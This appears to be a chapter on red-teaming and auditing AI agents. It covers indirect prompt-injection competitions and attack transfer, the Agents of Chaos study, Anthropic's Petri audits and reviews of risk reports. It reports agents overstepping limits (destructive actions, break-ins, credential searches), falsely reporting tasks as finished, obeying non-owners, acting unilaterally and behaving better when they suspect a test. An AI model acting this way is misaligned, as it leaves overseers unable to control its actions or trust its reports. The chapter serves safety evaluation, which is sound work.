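A hazard analysis can miss anything that its diagram leaves out. In red-teaming, people or machines test the running system by trying to make the agent fail. Participants in one month-long competition caused more than 62,000 failures, and many attacks that worked on one model also worked on others. Developers learn much less from a test in which nothing goes wrong, because the testers may have chosen the wrong scenarios or the model may have recognised that it was being tested.

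### Experts, crowds and automated auditors

In expert red-teaming, a small group of specialists spends days or weeks on one system and can follow up on anything odd. In an open competition, the organisers list harms and pay participants who get an agent to cause them, which brings in many more people and more varied ideas. In automated auditing, one AI model probes another, so a developer can repeat the same scenarios on every new model with little human effort.

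An expert red-teamer may come across a harm that nobody had listed, but a competition mostly reveals new ways of causing harms its organisers already had in mind. Competitions are therefore better for measuring how well an agent withstands attacks than for discovering new types of harm.

### Two competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition held in March and April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Participants attacked agents in simulated deployments, for example by trying to make a medical assistant reveal another patient's records. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor limited to indirect attacks, in which the attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final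 reply also gave the user no sign of it.

| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Scenarios in which the most robust model failed | All 44 | 13 of 37, leaving out four trial scenarios |

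The models, scenarios and rules all differed, so the similar success rates don't show that agents stayed equally vulnerable. In the 2025 competition, indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, while attacks typed straight into the chat succeeded in 5.7%. A developer that tested only what its own users might type would have missed the more serious weakness.

To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues tried each of 2,679 successful attacks on up to 15 models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded against each of the others between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks rarely transferred in the other direction, and none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Zou and colleagues had found the same asymmetry, and also that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. The attacks they collected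 also worked on two models that had not been in the competition.

Attacks that beat Opus 4.5 worked on a different model 44% of the time. That is not much lower than the rate at which attacks on robust models worked a second time on the same model. When the researchers repeated attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, at least half succeeded, but some failed. However, participants could adapt a successful attack from one model to the next, which may have inflated the transfer rates.

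These results suggest that developers should build safeguards from the failures of their most robust model. Failures of a weaker model may have simpler causes that no longer affect the stronger one. All the models in both competitions now have successors, so the success rates are out of date, but the asymmetry appeared in both years and seems more likely to last.

Attacks transferred less easily between kinds of work. Dziemian and colleagues listed the three most successful strategies for each of three kinds of work: using office-style tools, coding and operating a computer screen. Only one strategy appeared on more than one list. The main exception was a template that worked, with small changes, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. One participant submitted all 63 versions of it. A company's own red team of five or ten people could easily lack anyone who would think of such an attack,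 which is a good argument for opening some tests to outsiders.

The number of successful attacks on each model rose in a nearly straight line throughout the competition, so participants were not running out of successful attacks. They may still have been running out of new types of attack, since a participant could reuse a working attack with minor changes. Counting the types that succeeded only once, as in the Good–Turing estimate, would help to show whether they were.

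Participants could also see the whole conversation and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for, advantages that real attackers seldom have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The rates also provide little information about accidents such as the bridge deletion, where nobody is trying to mislead the agent.

### Agents in a live laboratory

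*Agents of Chaos*, published in February 2026, comes closer to ordinary use. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, chat access, file systems, a command line and memory that lasted between sessions. Some of the researchers' requests were harmless and others were attacks, and the researchers looked for failures that arose from combining these abilities.

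*Agents of Chaos* (2026) documents eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, revealed sensitive information, took destructive actions on their systems and used resources without limit. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed that it had not. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another.

Developers already knew about some of these problems from incidents such as Lemkin's with Replit. Others appeared because the agents were tested together, since an agent tested alone can't pass unsafe behaviour to another. The study was exploratory and its eleven cases were selected, so it can't show how often any of these failures would occur, but it does show that a small group can find many types of failure in two weeks if the agents have realistic tools and the testers are free to try anything.

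### How an automated audit works

Anthropic released its auditing tool, Petri, in October 2025. Someone auditing the architecture firm's agent would follow four steps:

1. The researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description in ordinary language of what to test. It might ask whether the agent checks before deleting a folder whose name resembles another's.
2. A model called the auditor makes a plan and simulates the agent's surroundings. It writes the user's messages, invents tools and makes up the results of the agent's commands. It can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach.
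3. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript for traits such as deception.
4. The researcher reads the most worrying transcripts.

Anthropic first used Petri to test 14 models with 111 seeds. Some tests placed the model in a fictional organisation, gave it routine work and buried evidence of wrongdoing in the files. Several models tried to report the organisation to outsiders. Anthropic then changed one feature at a time. Removing the model's explicit freedom to act independently had the largest effect, lowering GPT-5's reporting score from about 0.25 to below 0.05. Some models tried to report harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy, which suggests they were partly following the pattern of a familiar story.

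Red-teaming has an advantage over learning from a single incident, which leaves many explanations open. Someone investigating one real case in which an agent reported wrongdoing to the authorities might attribute the report to the seriousness of the wrongdoing and never learn how much it depended on a line in the agent's instructions.

However, models often recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave better than they otherwise would. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) addresses this with more realistic seeds and a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Together, these changes led to a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models stated that they were being tested. Nobody knows how much they reduced suspicions that the models did not state.

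Greater realism also had a drawback. Anthropic made the opportunities for misbehaviour less conspicuous, and some models then missed them. Their scores for taking drastic action without being asked fell partly for that reason. A developer comparing two versions of a test should therefore check how many runs of each reached the intended situation.

The scores can't be converted into a failure rate in real use either. As Anthropic notes, they depend on how many seeds could bring out a given behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary. If 10 of 100 seeds could lead a model to lie and it lies in half of those, it lies in 5% of runs. Adding 100 seeds that could not lead it to lie would halve that rate without any change to the model.

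In May 2026, Anthropic announced a third version of Petri and handed the tool over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that outsiders would see its results as neutral. An add-on called Dish tests a model together with the product built around it. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, it runs the model inside a real coding harness, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, with that product's own instructions and tools. Qu and colleagues found a large gap between harnesses, which an audit of the model alone could not have predicted.

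### Failures found before they caused harm

Testers had found early signs of two of the most serious problems of 2026. *Agents of Chaos* had described unsafe practices spreading between agents before OpenAI's agents began organising themselves through a message board in May. The scenarios that Anthropic added to Petri in January included collusion among several agents. Both projects covered this general type of problem, but neither tested hundreds of agents sharing an internal service, and a test of OpenAI's own system as it actually ran was still missing.

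The break-ins by Anthropic's models followed a similar pattern. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, but the company had seen milder forms in tests. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and then talked itself into doing it. Claude Mythos Preview had recklessly searched a system for users' credentials. The incidents showed how much harm this biased reasoning and recklessness could do over a long task with a real internet connection.

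Red-teaming can also find failures that may never matter. A model that reports sugar in candy to the authorities is behaving badly, but few companies will ever deploy a model where it could do this. Incidents are a better guide to which failures occur in real work, so a developer with limited time can use them to decide which of a red team's findings to fix first.

### Estimating what two searches have missed

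The overlap between an incident record and a red team's findings gives a rough estimate of how many types of failure both have missed, as it does with two hazard analyses. Ecologists call this method capture–recapture. If one search finds m types, another finds n, and k types appear in both, the estimated total is mn/k.

Suppose a developer's incidents reveal 40 types of problem and its red team finds 50, with 10 in common. The red team has then found a quarter of the types known from incidents. If it has also found a quarter of all the types that exist, there are 200 in total. Incidents and red-teaming have together revealed 80 of these, so 120 remain undiscovered.

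Chance alone makes this figure uncertain. An overlap of 7 would have given an estimate of 286, and an overlap of 14 an estimate of 143. Dependence between the searches can distort the estimate much more than chance does.

Some failures are easy for anyone to find, which makes the overlap misleadingly large. Suppose there are really 1,000 types, of which 20 are obvious and 980 obscure:

| | Obvious types | Obscure types | Total |
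|---|---|---|---|
| Types that exist | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Found through incidents | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Found by the red team | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Found by both | 9 | 1 | 10 |

The searches are independent within each group, and the counts are again 40, 50 and 10, so the formula still gives 200, a fifth of the true number. The estimate is also too low if the red team has read the incident reports and tries to reproduce the failures they describe.

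Searches that specialise in different areas distort the estimate in the other direction, making it too high. If there were 100 types of failure and two independent searches found 40 and 50 of them, about 20 would appear in both. But if incidents mainly revealed accidents while the red team concentrated on attacks, the two might share only 10, and the estimate would double to 200. A failure that neither search could find, such as one that appears only after ten hours of work, does not affect the overlap.

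In *One Technique Is Not Enough* (2011), Andrew Austin and Laurie Williams compared four ways of finding vulnerabilities in the same two electronic health record systems: exploratory manual attacks, planned manual attacks, automated attacks, and static analysis, in which a program examines the code without running it. No method found every type of vulnerability, and very few individual vulnerabilities turned up with more than one method. Planned manual attacks found the most design flaws, static analysis found the most coding errors, and automated attacks found the most vulnerabilities per hour.

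Applying the capture–recapture formula to these results would suggest a very large number of undiscovered vulnerabilities. The estimate would be too high, because the methods were used to find different things. Even so, a company that has used one method thoroughly will probably gain more from trying another than from repeating the first.

There seems to be no equivalent study of agents. The closest is Aviv and colleagues' study of a payment protocol, but it compared two analyses on paper and involved neither incidents nor red-teaming. A proper comparison would give four teams the same deployment and the same fixed number of hours. One team would study past incidents, another would do a hazard analysis, a third would attack the agent by hand and a fourth would run automated audits. Counting the types of problem that only one team found would show what each method adds.

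### What a clean result is worth

A red team that finds nothing may have tested a safe agent or may have missed a flaw. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of having a serious hidden flaw. A clean result lowers that chance to about 1% if the red team would catch such a flaw 90% of the time, but only to about 7% if it would catch it 30% of the time. Developers therefore need to know how often the red team catches such flaws before they can be much reassured by a clean result.

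In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

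The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic checked it. Their reasoning matters for later models because limited capability is a temporary protection. A more capable model could pass the same tests and still be much more dangerous.

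In an earlier review, from March 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's confidence rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. But an early version of the model had broken into an outside organisation's machine during a test in January, and Anthropic did not discover this until August. Because the break-in did not happen in public use, it doesn't directly contradict METR, but it shows that a serious incident can stay hidden for months.

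An audit can miss a problem if its tests are too short. The runs that led to Anthropic's four incidents each took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, while the agents in the 2026 competition had a single turn, which could include several commands. Mythos 5 began to ignore reminders of its limits after a few turns, and a test that stopped earlier would miss this.

Making tests more realistic may not fully stop models from recognising them. Anthropic found that Claude models often mistake harmful situations for tests even when the transcript comes from real use. The situations that testers most need to examine may therefore look like tests to a model, however realistic the details are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

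A developer can measure how well an audit works by training copies of a model to misbehave in particular ways, then asking auditors who don't know the flaws to find them. If they find 6 of 20 planted flaws, their catch rate is about 30%. Auditors could miss a flaw if they choose the wrong tests. The variant Anthropic trained on tasks that encouraged cheating, for example, looked well behaved in tests that had no obvious grader. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so the measured rate is probably an upper limit.

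### Turning incidents into better tests

Incidents can supply something that red teams often lack, which is a realistic starting point. Anthropic recommends real incidents as one of the best sources of ideas for Petri's seeds. An audit can then change the details that an ordinary replay keeps fixed. For the bridge incident, the firm could vary the following:

| What changes | Example | What a failure would show |
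|---|---|---|
| Folder names | The live drawings are in `bridge-current` | Confusing names were not the only cause |
| Task | Archive old invoices | The problem extends to other work in the firm |
| Tool | Delete files through a cloud service | A safeguard tied to the command line is too narrow |
| Harness | Run the agent in another product | The product's own protections were not enough |
| Model | Use the next version | The upgrade did not remove the problem |

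Three versions of each of the five features give 243 combinations. That is far too many for people to act out, but Anthropic ran 362 automated audits of each model for Petri 2.0. As in any safeguard test, the firm doing the testing also needs runs without the safeguard, runs with harmless clean-ups and some held-out combinations. It should also use more than one auditor model.

Such variations mainly test near transfer and cross-deployment transfer, because they are all based on an incident in which a folder was deleted. To look for new types of failure, the firm also needs testers who start from the agent's tools and permissions, as the researchers in *Agents of Chaos* did, and who have not read the incident file. Any failure that appears in both their findings and the firm's incidents is then one they found independently, which makes the overlap more informative.
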